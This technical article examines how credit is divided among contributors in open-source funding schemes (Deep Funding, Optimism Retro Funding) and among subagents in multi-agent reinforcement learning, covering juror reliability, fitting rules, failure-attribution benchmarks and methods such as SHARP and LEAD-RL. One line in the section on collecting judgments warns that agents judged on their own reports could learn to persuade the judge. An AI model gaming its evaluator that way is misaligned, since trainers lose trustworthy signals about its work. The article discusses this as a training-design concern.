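EigenTrust's formula, when expanded, also adds up every path into a node, multiplying the link weights along each path and multiplying by a further 1 − α at each link. Deep Funding would give the same result if p supplied the direct shares and every project had an originality score of α, except for projects at the end of a chain, which keep everything that reaches them. But Deep Funding's jurors can decide that Solidity is more original than Brave, whereas EigenTrust applies the same α to every node.

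Open Source Observer runs the algorithm once on the package links and once on the links through developers, then combines each tool's two scores. A tool qualifies only if at least three active blockchain projects depend on it or ten of their developers have engaged with it. If a project uses several packages from the same tool and the same registry, they count as one link, so splitting a tool's code into more packages on that registry doesn't raise its score.

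Optimism's voters didn't choose the projects. They chose among three versions of the algorithm, which Carl Cervone's *Retro Funding S7* presented to them:

- Arcturus favored widely used tools and gave package links more weight than developer activity.
- Bellatrix favored fast-growing tools, discounted older activity steeply and preferred packages in the newer language Rust.
- Canopus gave the most weight to developer activity.

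At least 44 voters had to take part, and each could approve more than one option. In simulations on past data, Ethers.js, OpenZeppelin and wevm were among the top five under all three versions, so the choice of version mattered more for other tools. Cervone reports in *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round* that Arcturus won the vote and that the first month's evaluation covered 151 applicants with 345 repositories.

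The vote didn't work as intended. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that many voters picked the algorithm that was best for their favorite projects, and others struggled to understand how the algorithms differed. Optimism dropped the vote for the next season and left the algorithms to Open Source Observer. Optimism also said that giving different package links in the graph different weights had greatly improved the results, although the algorithm still needed a better way to separate direct from indirect dependencies.

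Optimism's later spending review, *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings*, judged the return on Retro Funding unclear, and Optimism cut the developer-tool budget from 8 million to 3.65 million OP. The season's common goal was to increase the value of assets deposited in Optimism's group of networks. The review could not reduce Retro Funding's effect to that one measure or separate it from the effects of other programs, and it warned that its correlations didn't prove causation.

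But deposits are a poor test of a credit method. A better compiler may take years to attract deposits, and a program could divide its money fairly among tools even if the total was too large. The review therefore gives reason to doubt the size of the budget, but it doesn't show whether EigenTrust assigned the right share to each tool.

### What local weights miss

The Shapley shares of the fault repair come from the full table of coalition values, so they provide a check on the judged weights. The table below scales them to add up to 1:

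| | L | P | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weights, multiplied | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value, scaled | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The two methods rank the subtasks in the same order, but by the Shapley standard the judge gave the tests too much credit and the patch too little. The gap comes from the judge's numbers, not from multiplying them. If the judge had given the patch 0.87 of the result and an originality score of 0.66, the shares would match. But to choose those numbers, the judge would have needed to know how the team performs with different pieces missing, and local questions were supposed to make that information unnecessary.

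The method has a deeper problem with substitutes and complements. Suppose two programs, A and B, both need a library Z to work. A and B are substitutes if either one is enough for the result, and complements if the result needs both.

A judge would give A and B half of the result each in both cases, since they play equal parts. Asked about A alone, the judge would split its credit equally with Z, since neither is any use without the other, and do the same for B. The local answers are identical in the two cases, but the Shapley values are not:

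| | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weights, in both cases | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value if either program is enough | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Shapley value if both are necessary | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When either program is enough, the result is still possible without A or without B, but not without Z. The local weights give Z too little credit because someone looking only at A and Z can't see that B could replace A. When both programs are needed, A, B and Z are equally necessary, and Z gets too much because it collects credit along two paths.

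Niemerg's comparisons account for how hard a dependency would be to replace, so a library with many rivals can get a lower weight within a project. But they cover one project at a time, so they wouldn't show that two projects are substitutes for each other while both rely on the same library. This is common in Ethereum, where several competing programs can run the network.

A fixed weight also doesn't change with how a project is used. If a web library passes 30% of its credit to an encryption package, the package gets 30% of the credit the library receives from every app, including apps that never encrypt anything. Errors also compound along a path. If three successive weights are each 20% too high, the final share is 73% too high.

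These weaknesses matter less when the projects do different jobs and the paths are short. Deep Funding has only two levels below Ethereum, which limits how much errors can build up. The method is harder to defend for teams of agents that duplicate each other's searches or produce work that is useful only in combination.

### Why subtasks are harder to weigh than software projects

People can take time to judge a software project because it exists for years and they can reuse the answer, but a subtask exists for only one rollout. Gitcoin estimates that a juror needs 2 to 20 minutes per question. At two minutes each, making ten judgments for each of 10,000 rollouts would take more than 3,300 hours. A language model would have to make most of these judgments, with people checking a small sample.

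If GRPO normalizes each agent's rewards separately, the weights have to vary from rollout to rollout. When the locator always receives 0.32 of the team's reward, for example, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.32, and the locator gets the same advantages as it would from the full reward.

Payments also can't fall below zero, whereas training has to discourage harmful work. If a subagent's false report nearly ruins a repair, its weight should be negative, but Deep Funding's weights run from 0 to 1. Failed runs are as much of a problem here as for Shapley shares, because they leave no reward to pass down the graph.

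Agents have one advantage over software projects because a trainer can rerun them. A model could supply the local weights for every rollout, and the trainer could rerun a small sample of them with subtasks removed or replaced, including pairs of subtasks that might be substitutes. Those reruns would provide the objective check that Gasquez found missing from Deep Funding.

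## How reliable judgments of contribution are

When the work can't be rerun, nobody knows the true shares, but a funder can check how often jurors agree, whether each juror's answers are consistent, and how much the weights change when one juror is removed. Jurors who agree may all be making the same mistake, but if they disagree a lot, the payments depend on who happened to vote.

### Two accounts of the Deep Funding jurors

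Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 Deep Funding jurors made 611 comparisons. Thirty jurors compared projects that Ethereum relies on directly, all substantial pieces of software. The other 21 compared those projects' dependencies, which range from essential libraries to small scripting tools. When exactly two jurors judged the same pair, they picked the same winner 63% of the time for the projects and 89% for the dependencies.

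The 63% agreement rate comes from only 60 pairs and the 89% rate from only 28, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 74% and from 73% to 96%, respectively. Two jurors choosing at random would agree half the time. If every juror has the same chance of picking the more popular project in a pair, that chance is about 75% when agreement is 63%, and about 94% when agreement is 89%.

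Jurors typically took 2.8 minutes per comparison for the direct projects and 1.3 minutes for the dependencies. Longer thought seldom led to a very different answer on the direct projects. On dependencies, the slower of two jurors usually named a smaller multiple but rarely a different winner. An early analysis concluded that jurors should make more decisions, faster. The evidence for that is thin, because the times are gaps between votes, which include typing, and jurors probably spend longer on pairs they find hard. There was also no correct answer to measure improvement against.

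Niemerg, who later built the Verdict tool for collecting judgments, is more pessimistic in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, but his figure is similar. He counts about 650 comparisons from the trial and finds that jurors disagreed about which project should rank higher 40% of the time. They therefore agreed 60% of the time, close to the 63% for direct projects. A third count, by Gasquez in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, covers 407 of the comparisons. Only 69 of its 321 different pairs had more than one juror, and the jurors were unanimous on 58% of those.

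The two accounts sound different mainly because the early analysis emphasized the 89%, while Niemerg was looking for faults to fix. The 89% is also less impressive given his description of the dependency lists, which mixed build tools and test libraries with software that Ethereum can't run without. He calls comparing them absurd, and people agree on such pairs because the answer is obvious. The figure of about 60% better reflects how well jurors can divide money among serious projects.

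### How many times more valuable

Jurors estimated how many times more valuable the winning project in each comparison was, and their median answer was 5. Niemerg fitted one set of weights to all the comparisons and found a median ratio between projects of only 1.8. He concludes that jurors exaggerated differences roughly threefold.

Disagreement could explain much of that gap even if no juror exaggerates. Suppose every juror gives a ratio of 5 and favors the more popular project 72% of the time, which produces 60% agreement. When the ratios are averaged on a logarithmic scale, the 28% of judgments that favor the other project cancel an equal share of the majority, so the average ratio falls to 5^0.44, or about 2. A fitted ratio of 1.8 may therefore reflect jurors who hold strong but opposite views.

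Jurors are still least reliable when judging how much more one contribution is worth than another. Gasquez found no juror who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But jurors did contradict themselves about amounts, for example by rating A at 3 times B, B at 2 times C, and A at only 2 times C instead of 6.

One extreme answer can also affect everybody's payment. A juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After all the comparisons were reconciled, Solidity received roughly 25% of the money. Niemerg doesn't give Solidity's share without that rating, so it isn't clear how much of the 25% came from it. The original app didn't show the juror the rating's effect. Gasquez measured each juror's influence by removing all of that juror's comparisons and refitting the weights. Removing one juror's 17 comparisons, 4% of the data,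 changed the weights by an average of 34%. No other juror's removal changed them by more than about 5%.

### Turning comparisons into weights

The effect of an extreme answer depends on the fitting rule. Suppose four jurors compare the patch (P), the location (L) and the tests (T) from the fault repair. The first says that P is worth 2 times L, the second that L is worth 2 times T, the third that P is worth 4 times T, and the fourth that P is worth 64 times T. The first three answers exactly fit weights for P, L and T in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

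Least squares works on a logarithmic scale, so the four answers can be written as 1, 1, 2 and 6 doublings. The ratio 4 : 2 : 1 fits three of the answers exactly and misses the other by 4 doublings, which gives a sum of squared errors of 16. The smallest possible sum is 9.6, reached by placing P 3.6 doublings above T and L 1.8 doublings above T, which spreads the error over all four answers.

Huber loss treats small errors like least squares but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. For an error u and a threshold δ, it is

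ρ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ δ, and δ(|u| − δ/2) otherwise

With a threshold of one doubling, P ends up 2.67 doublings above T.

The Bradley-Terry model, in its standard form, ignores the multiples and uses only who won:

probability that a juror prefers i to j = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

All four jurors here agree on the order, so the best fit would give P all the credit. A common remedy is to add imaginary comparisons, such as one win each way for every pair.

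| Fitting rule | P | L | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three answers only, by least squares or Huber | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| All four, least squares | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| All four, Huber loss | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| All four, Bradley-Terry with imaginary wins | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The same four jurors' judgments give the tests 6% or 16% of the credit, depending on the method used to combine them. If the fourth juror had said 999 instead of 64, least squares would have raised P to 0.84, while the Huber and Bradley-Terry weights would not have changed.

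Huber loss can also produce more extreme weights than least squares. If two jurors say that A is worth 5 times B and a third says that B is worth 5 times A, least squares puts the ratio of A to B at 1.7 and Huber loss puts it at 3.5. Huber loss gives less weight to the dissenter, which limits the effect of one wild answer but also reduces the influence of an honest minority.

A different weakness of Bradley-Terry is that its ratios measure how consistently jurors prefer one project, so if everyone thought A slightly better than B, A would get nearly all the money. Gitcoin describes a debate over whether to stop asking jurors how many times better one project is than another. The organizers kept the question because they feared that dropping it would spread money too evenly and reward projects that split their code into several repositories. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation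 from Paired Comparisons* offers a compromise that accepts graded answers. If the scores also start from a bell-shaped prior, a new comparison can change them only by a limited amount.

Gasquez says in his notes on Deep Funding that the choice of formula, which differed between the trial's contest and its market, had a very large effect on project rewards. Under Huber loss, the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals got 30%, which jurors found unreasonable. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin used a squared-error fit that gave the same repository 16.8%. But duemelin used only 374 of the comparisons, so the gap reflects differences in both the formula and the data.

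### What made judging easier

Niemerg built Verdict to address the problems he found in the trial. It shows each juror an AI-written summary of both projects, which jurors praised more than any other feature. Several compared unfamiliar projects they might otherwise have skipped. Removing irrelevant dependencies also helped, and several maintainers told Niemerg that the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case.

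Almost all the judgments about dependencies came from live sessions between an organizer and a maintainer, in person or on a call. Maintainers needed to talk through what "impact" meant before they could put a number on it. These sessions produced the best data, but they don't scale.

Some sensible ideas for collecting judgments failed. Jurors disliked being asked to name the least valuable project because they would have had to look through the whole list first. Niemerg also asked them to find a project similar in value to a given one, because close comparisons carry the most information, but jurors found this harder than judging a random pair. Only about 20 people completed the full set of questions after a public launch that Buterin shared.

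Niemerg concludes that motivation, not the interface, was the main obstacle. He proposes making each project eligible for money only after someone connected with it has completed the evaluation. This would bring in people who know the software, but they would also have a stake in the result. His evidence about the tool is user feedback and participation, which shows that Verdict made judging easier. He gives no rates of agreement from before and after the changes, and his evidence doesn't show whether the judgments became more accurate.

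### When the form already contains an answer

Verdict's pre-filled dependency weights make the maintainers' judgments hard to interpret. A maintainer who leaves a library's weight at the 0.2 already shown may agree with it, be indifferent or lack time, so the number isn't necessarily an estimate, as it would be on a blank form. This matters because the maintainers' final numbers became the answers that contest entrants had to predict.

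One entrant, Anas, treated the pre-filled weights as his strongest evidence. Blending in other public signals, such as shared contributors, reduced his error by only 12%, even though he tuned the blend on the same 162 published answers he measured it against. Another entrant in Gitcoin's collection of submissions trained a model to predict only the jurors' changes to the pre-filled weights. A dependency's rank in the pre-filled list still accounted for 60% of the importance of all the model's inputs, and the entrant called the result "essentially a rank-calibrator". A good score in this contest therefore shows that a model can predict the weights jurors submit, but it is weak evidence of what each library contributed.

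However, jurors didn't accept everything. In the published answers for Prysm, a program for running part of the Ethereum network, three dependencies have exactly 0.20 each, which looks more like a person typing round numbers than the output of a fitting program. Ash, another entrant, found that language models rated the immer library as easily replaced, while in the published answers it has 11% of the credit for the dependencies of Hardhat, a developer tool.

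Comparisons between the main projects had a similar loop. Verdict showed jurors a recommended winner and multiple, produced by a model that Niemerg anchored to Gasquez's weights. He instructed the model to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. The project summaries also depended on the weights, because the model that wrote the summaries was told where each project ranked. Gitcoin's collection records that Gasquez also entered the contest that scored models against jurors' answers. Niemerg describes all this openly, and nothing suggests that anyone sought an advantage. But each juror who follows a recommendation moves the answers used for scoring toward one entrant's earlier weights.

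An organizer could measure how strongly the pre-filled weights anchor jurors by changing some of those weights at random. If raising a library's starting weight by 0.10 raises its final weight by 0.08 on average, jurors are keeping four-fifths of the change. The organizer could also give a random group of jurors a blank form to see whether they arrive at similar weights on their own.

### Models as judges of agent runs

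The funding trial gives some reason for optimism about language models, which would have to make most of the judgments on subtasks. Gasquez had nine language models make 612 comparisons of the same 45 repositories, and weights fitted to those comparisons led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any juror data. Adding the jurors' comparisons didn't improve the score. Niemerg was less successful when he asked models to imitate particular jurors, because the models tended to choose whichever project came first and to answer 5 regardless of the projects.

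Predicting an opinion about well-known software is also easier than finding a mistake in the record of an unfamiliar run. Researchers call this second task failure attribution. A judge reads a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition of a decisive error, which is a step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success when the run continued from there. Several steps can qualify, and the benchmark counts the earliest as the answer. If the locator in the fault repair gave the wrong location and a bad patch followed, the locator would get all the blame, provided that correcting the location alone would have saved the run.

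The first widely used benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs by two agent systems, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). One part comes from teams that software assembled automatically and the other from a hand-built team. The original step accuracies were 25.5% and 8.8%, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) records. By August 2026 the scores had risen considerably. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares two ways of using Anthropic's model Opus 5:

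| Method | Step, automatic teams | Agent, automatic teams | Step, hand-built team | Agent, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going through the run step by step | 42.40% | 54.40% | 25.86% | 58.62% |
| With influence graphs | 55.20% | 71.20% | 29.31% | 63.79% |

The 55.20% was a new record, but on the hand-built team, two other methods had already matched the 29.31%. One of them, CHIEF, named the right agent in 72.41% of runs. That part of the benchmark has only 58 runs, so 29.31% is 17 correct answers, and small differences between methods mean little.

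These accuracies may be high enough to help training on average. In a team of three, a judge that blames the right agent 71% of the time and splits its mistakes evenly would blame each of the other two about 15% of the time. Over many runs, the agent at fault would receive most of the penalties. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because more runs won't correct them. If the judge always misses skipped checks, for instance, training would keep penalizing whichever agent acted next.

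Some of the errors may come from the benchmark rather than the judge. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that annotators can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure, because they have different correct ways of doing the task in mind. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the first failure from which a run can't recover, and finds that this isn't always the step labeled in Who&When. Real runs also tend to contain more than one mistake. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the TRAIL benchmark has 841 errors in 148 runs, nearly six per run.

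Who&When Pro avoids most of this ambiguity by creating the failures. Its developers took successful runs, inserted an error into each and kept those that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This produced 12,326 runs in which the inserted error is known to have changed the outcome. Finding the error in single-agent runs is now so nearly solved that *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on runs by teams.

High scores on inserted errors call for caution, however, because *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can reveal the answer without any checking of the work. The same audit shows that scores giving partial credit can mislead. On another benchmark, Aegis, blaming every agent in every run ties with GPT-4.1 on such a score, but falls 19 points behind when the judge must name exactly the right set of agents. For Who&When itself, the main concern in *Structural Baselines Matter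 for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* is the position of the labeled step. If decisive errors usually come early, a judge can do well by always naming an early step, so accuracy is meaningful only as a gain over that kind of guess.

These benchmarks all test how well a judge assigns blame for failed runs. A judge that can find the decisive error may still be unable to divide the credit for a success among three subagents that all did useful work.

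### Collecting judgments on subtasks

Trainers who need judged weights for subtasks can avoid many of these problems:

1. Ask about a specific change. "Would the repair have worked if the patch-writer had received only the name of the file where the error appeared?" has an answer that a rerun can check. "Was the location more valuable than the tests?" does not.
2. Ask which contribution mattered more before asking by how much, and offer a few broad sizes instead of a blank box. Then show the judge the resulting shares, so that a multiple of 999 isn't a surprise later.
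3. Have two judges answer some of the same questions. Measuring an agreement rate near 60% to within five points takes about 370 such pairs, far more than the Deep Funding trial had.
4. Don't compare everything. Twenty subtasks form 190 pairs, and *implementing active ranking* (2026) describes choosing each next pair according to what the earlier answers have left uncertain. Every subtask still needs a chain of comparisons linking it to the others, or the fit can't place it on the same scale.
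5. Choose the fitting rule before seeing the answers. Afterwards, fit the weights again without each judge in turn and with a second rule, and collect more judgments wherever the shares change a lot.
6. Hide suggested weights from a random portion of the judges. For model judges, also present each pair in both orders and discard the preference if it changes with the order.
7. Tell a judge of failed runs to separate the agent that introduced an error from those that passed it on, and to ignore errors that the team later corrected. The prompts in *CoLFA* (2026) do this, and they assess each step by the information available at that point.
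8. Compare the judge with a trivial rule, such as always blaming the first agent. Gasquez (2025), in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, asks the same of funding schemes, which he thinks should have to beat an expert's ten-minute guess.
9. Rerun a sample of the judged steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent attempt the suspected step again and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. If the judge blames a step and new attempts at it leave the success rate unchanged, the agent may fail there every time, so the trainer should also try a corrected version before rejecting the judgment.

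Reruns matter most when the judge reads reports written by the agents it is judging, because training could then teach those agents to persuade it.

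## Training agents on credit shares: methods and results

A credit share, whether from reruns or a judge, affects an agent only after the trainer converts it into an advantage. A careless conversion can distort the shares or cancel them out.

### From a credit share to an update

Most methods keep the outcome reward and add the credit to it:

reward of agent i = outcome reward + w × credit of agent i

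When w is zero, every agent gets the same reward. A larger w separates the agents' rewards more, but it also makes errors in the credit matter more. The trainer then subtracts a mean and usually divides by a standard deviation. After that division, multiplying the whole reward by ten has no effect, so only the relative size of its two parts matters.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also inflate trivial differences. Suppose a subagent's reward is its credit alone, which is 0.02 in one of eight rollouts and zero in the rest. That rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if its credit had been 1.

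The trainer can average the shares over all agents or separately for each role. In the fault-repair team, the Shapley shares of the location, patch and tests are 0.27, 0.52 and 0.12, with a common mean of 0.3. Subtracting the common mean gives the test-writer −0.18 on average, even if it does its job well. Over very many rollouts this offset cancels, because it pushes down all of the test-writer's possible outputs equally and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. With four or eight rollouts per task, it adds noise. Using a separate mean for each role removes the offset, but requires the same role to exist in every rollout. If the orchestrator creates one locator in the first rollout and two searchers in the second, neither searcher is an obvious counterpart to the locator.

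When a reward has several parts, the trainer must also decide whether to normalize them before or after adding them up. In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested both options on an orchestrator that earned separate rewards for success, low cost and well-formed plans. Normalizing each part first scored 1.3 to 2.0 points higher. A success at high cost and a failure at low cost can have the same total, so normalizing only the total treats them the same.

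### One model in every role

Developers often use a single model for every role in the team, with a different prompt for each. The trainer can assign a different advantage to each role's text, but all the updates change the same weights. A team with many subagents therefore produces many updates for the subagent role and only one for the orchestrator, unless the trainer corrects for the number of agents.

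SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, averages the update over all agents in a rollout, so its orchestrator gets a quarter of the total weight with three subagents and a sixteenth with fifteen. Wu and colleagues instead give their main agent full weight and let the subagents share a fixed amount, which falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training. With ten subagents, each one's update has a weight of about 0.02 by the end. Wu and colleagues' rule seems better for a team of varying size, since the main agent doesn't learn more slowly just because it delegates more.

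Freezing one role, as Kimi K2.5's developers did with the subagents, avoids this balancing problem. But Wu and colleagues point out that if the updated model later plays both roles, the orchestrator will have learned to work with subagents that are no longer in use.

### SHARP's three rewards

SHARP dates from February 2026 and comes from the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi and several universities. A planner splits a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out by searching the web or running Python code. Each agent's reward is

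0.9 × outcome + 0.9 × credit + 0.1 × tool score

Every agent gets the same outcome, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A worker's credit is the outcome minus the outcome with its work masked (leave-one-out credit), and the planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' credits. The tool score is the average validity of an agent's tool calls.

The table shows what a worker with faultless tool calls would earn in four rollouts, one of each possible kind:

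| Actual run | Run with the worker masked | Reward | Advantage in SHARP | Advantage from the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 1.9 | +1.34 | +1 |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 1.0 | +0.45 | +1 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.1 | −0.45 | −1 |
| Fails | Succeeds | −0.8 | −1.34 | −1 |

SHARP gives more credit to a worker that saved a run than to one that merely took part, but even a free-rider in a successful run earns a positive advantage. Workers can earn positive credit only in successful runs and negative credit only in failed ones, so a worker gets no penalty for a misleading report that the rest of the team overcame.

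The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B in every role. The developers trained it on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, which require several linked facts, with eight rollouts per question and 180 updates on 64 GPUs. They tested it on 200 other MuSiQue questions and on three benchmarks not used for training: GAIA-text (general assistant tasks), WebWalkerQA (finding information by following links) and FRAMES (combining facts from several documents).

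The baselines ranged from plain prompting to trained teams. These are the most informative ones, all built on the same model:

| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
| Single agent, trained with GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| COA, a trained chain of agents | 44.28 | 32.00 | 7.22 | 32.10 | 28.90 |
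| MATPO, a team trained on a shared outcome reward | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The paper's abstract reports a 14.05% improvement over multi-agent approaches, based on comparing SHARP's average score with the mean of four baselines, one of them untrained. SHARP gains 1.75 points, or 5.7%, over MATPO, the closest comparison, with almost no gain on FRAMES.

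In an ablation on MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00 without credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only and 50.76 with both. The developers conclude that the two kinds of credit reinforce each other, since the joint gain of 3.76 points is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Credit probably helped, but the test is too small to establish that conclusion. With 200 questions, the joint gain amounts to seven or eight questions and each separate gain to one or two, while the standard error of a single score is about 3.5 points. GAIA-text showed the same pattern more weakly, with separate gains of 0.65 and 0.88 and a joint gain of 2.05.

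The baseline also leaves the tool score's effect unclear. The paper reports 47.00 both for MATPO, which doesn't have SHARP's tool score, and for SHARP with the credit turned off, which should still have it. Either the tool score made no difference or the developers used one result for both.

Computing the credits nearly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

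### How close SHARP comes to the Shapley value

Leave-one-out credit already differs from the Shapley value, and SHARP takes two further shortcuts.

SHARP masks one worker in the recorded run and keeps the other agents' work, so that worker's finding remains in any later report that used it. In the repair team, masking the location but keeping the recorded patch would leave a working repair, so the locator would get 0 credit. A complete rerun without the locator would give it 0.6, and its Shapley share is 0.27. Early steps in a chain are therefore likely to get too little credit. The error is smaller when workers search independently and report directly to the planner, which is closer to what SHARP's workers do.

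SHARP also compares one run with one masked run, so a worker's credit is always −1, 0 or 1. The planner writes a new answer in the masked run, which may succeed or fail by luck. During training, the share of workers with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. If luck produces undeserved positive credit as often as undeserved negative credit, up to a third of the workers with positive credit after training may have it by chance.

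The other 83% received zero credit. The developers suggest that much of this work could be redundant or neutral. But two useful workers who could replace each other also each get zero credit, as does good work in a run that fails for another reason, so the 83% overstates the waste.

SHARP can also class an accurate report as harmful, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet, and the planner passed this on. With the report masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which matched the expected answer. An exact Shapley value would make the same mistake, because it is also based on the outcome reward.

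### Comparing plans under one decomposition

A planner makes several decisions before any subagent starts work, and a single score doesn't show which one caused a failure. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) separates two of these decisions. Its planner, also built on Qwen3-8B, first splits the task into subtasks. It then chooses how to handle each subtask, for example with one worker, a debate between several, or a draft checked by reviewers. A separate program selects the workers from six frozen models.

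For each training task, the planner writes eight decompositions and then eight plans for each decomposition, and the system executes all 64. If Q is the quality of a result and c is the number of worker calls, then

reward of a plan = Q × e^(−0.01c)

advantage of a plan = its reward − mean reward of the eight plans under the same decomposition

advantage of a decomposition = mean Q of its eight plans − mean Q of all 64

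A success that took five calls scores 0.95, and one that took twenty scores 0.82. A failure scores 0 regardless of how many calls it took. Wu and Lu don't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in score stay small.

The following example uses two ways of splitting the software repair, with four plans each and no charge for calls:

| Decomposition | Plans that succeed | Advantage of the decomposition | Advantage of each successful plan | Advantage of each failed plan |
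|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three subtasks | 3 of 4 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Two subtasks | 1 of 4 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

The only successful plan with two subtasks gets a large positive advantage, while the decomposition behind it gets a negative one. Outcome-only training over the same eight runs would give both an advantage of +0.5, reinforcing the worse decomposition. C3 similarly compares alternative messages from the same point in a run.

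Wu and Lu tested versions of the system on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, planning and other tasks:

| Version | Average score | Worker calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Both decisions at once, shared outcome reward | 48.5 | 6.29 |
| Two stages | 49.2 | 7.33 |
| With information on how well the workers suit each subtask | 49.6 | 7.52 |
| With separate credit for each stage | 51.9 | 7.78 |
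| With the charge for calls (the full method) | 51.5 | 5.35 |

Separate credit produced the largest gain, 2.3 points. All the trained versions used the same number of rollouts, so extra data can't explain the gain. However, the full training run executed about 410,000 plans, which is a high number.

When Wu and Lu kept the learned decompositions but gave each subtask to a single worker, the system still scored 50.4 with only 1.68 calls per task. Since each subtask then takes one call, the average decomposition had fewer than two subtasks, which means the planner had largely learned to leave tasks whole. The result is good evidence for separating the credit of two planning decisions, but it provides little evidence about long tasks with many subtasks. The method also doesn't train the workers or divide credit among them.

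*E³-ORCH* uses a similar comparison while a task is under way. Its orchestrator repeatedly sets an intermediate goal and plans the work needed to reach it. The trainer returns to one of these decisions, has the orchestrator make it again and completes the task from there. The agents that carry out the work stay frozen. A decision receives credit according to how convincingly the runs that follow it beat a record of no successes. One success in one attempt receives 0.83, four in four receive 0.996 and no successes receive 0.5.

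Replacing this scheme with independent complete rollouts lowered the average score from 52.3 to 48.8 in mathematics, from 66.5 to 62.3 on household and shopping tasks, and from 14.2 to 10.0 on deep research. These results support comparing decisions from a shared history, but the change also affects how Liu and colleagues calculate the cost penalty.

### Changing one field of a plan

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, first released in May 2026 under the name LEMON, assign credit to parts of a written plan. For each agent, the plan lists a duty, a model size (7, 14 or 32 billion parameters) and the earlier agents whose output it will read. The trainer makes one change to the plan, runs the edited version and compares the rewards:

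ΔR = reward of the original plan − reward of the edited plan

An edit removes one link between agents, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or moves one agent to the next smaller model. The trainer reruns only the edited agent and those downstream of it, and reuses the other agents' outputs.

The trainer doesn't turn ΔR into an advantage. It adds a second loss that makes the better version of the field more probable:

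loss = −weight × log σ(0.1 × sign(ΔR) × (s_original − s_edited))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and s is the average log-probability that the orchestrator assigns to the tokens in that field. The weight grows with the size of ΔR up to a cap of 0.5, and differences below 0.01 have no effect. If the orchestrator gave the patch-writer the largest model but the team did better with the medium one, the loss raises the probability of "medium" relative to "large" in that field, without directly changing the rest of the plan. Ordinary GRPO training on the whole plan continues at the same time, and this second loss has a weight of only 0.05.

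| Benchmark | GRPO alone | With credit for edited fields | With that credit doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.08 | 84.32 | 78.38 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.40 | 94.32 | 87.33 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 85.43 | 86.22 | 77.56 |

The gains are small. The 0.79-point gain on AQuA amounts to two questions out of 254. The trained plans used 10% to 32% fewer tokens, but training took 21.6% more tokens. All three kinds of edit make a plan simpler, and the reward includes a bonus for using few tokens, so one would expect training on this comparison to reduce token use first.

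The last column shows that raising the credit weight from 0.05 to 0.10 made the results 5 to 8 points worse than using no credit at all. Anyone who trains agents with this method should tune that weight first.

Wu and Lu adapted the editing method to their own system, where it scored 49.2, while their two-stage method scored 51.5 with a similar number of calls. Part of the gap comes from the extra information about workers that their planner receives, since their version with that information but without separate credit scored 49.6. Both methods leave the subagents untrained, and Chen and colleagues tested *COLLATOR* only on short questions, not on the long runs where credit is hardest to assign.

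### Labelling each subagent's report

LEAD-RL, the deep-research method that Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, trains the subagents too and needs no extra runs of the team. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads each subagent's instructions, report and search results, together with the correct answer to the question. It labels the report helpful if it contains supported information that advances the search, harmful if it makes a materially misleading claim, and neutral otherwise. Ruling out a plausible wrong answer counts as helpful, while guessing the right answer without evidence counts as neutral. If the model's confidence in its label is below 0.8, the report is treated as neutral.

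The judge doesn't see the team's final answer, so it can't simply call every report in a failed run harmful. The label then limits the sign of the team's advantage A:

helpful: max(A, 0)

neutral: A

harmful: min(A, 0)

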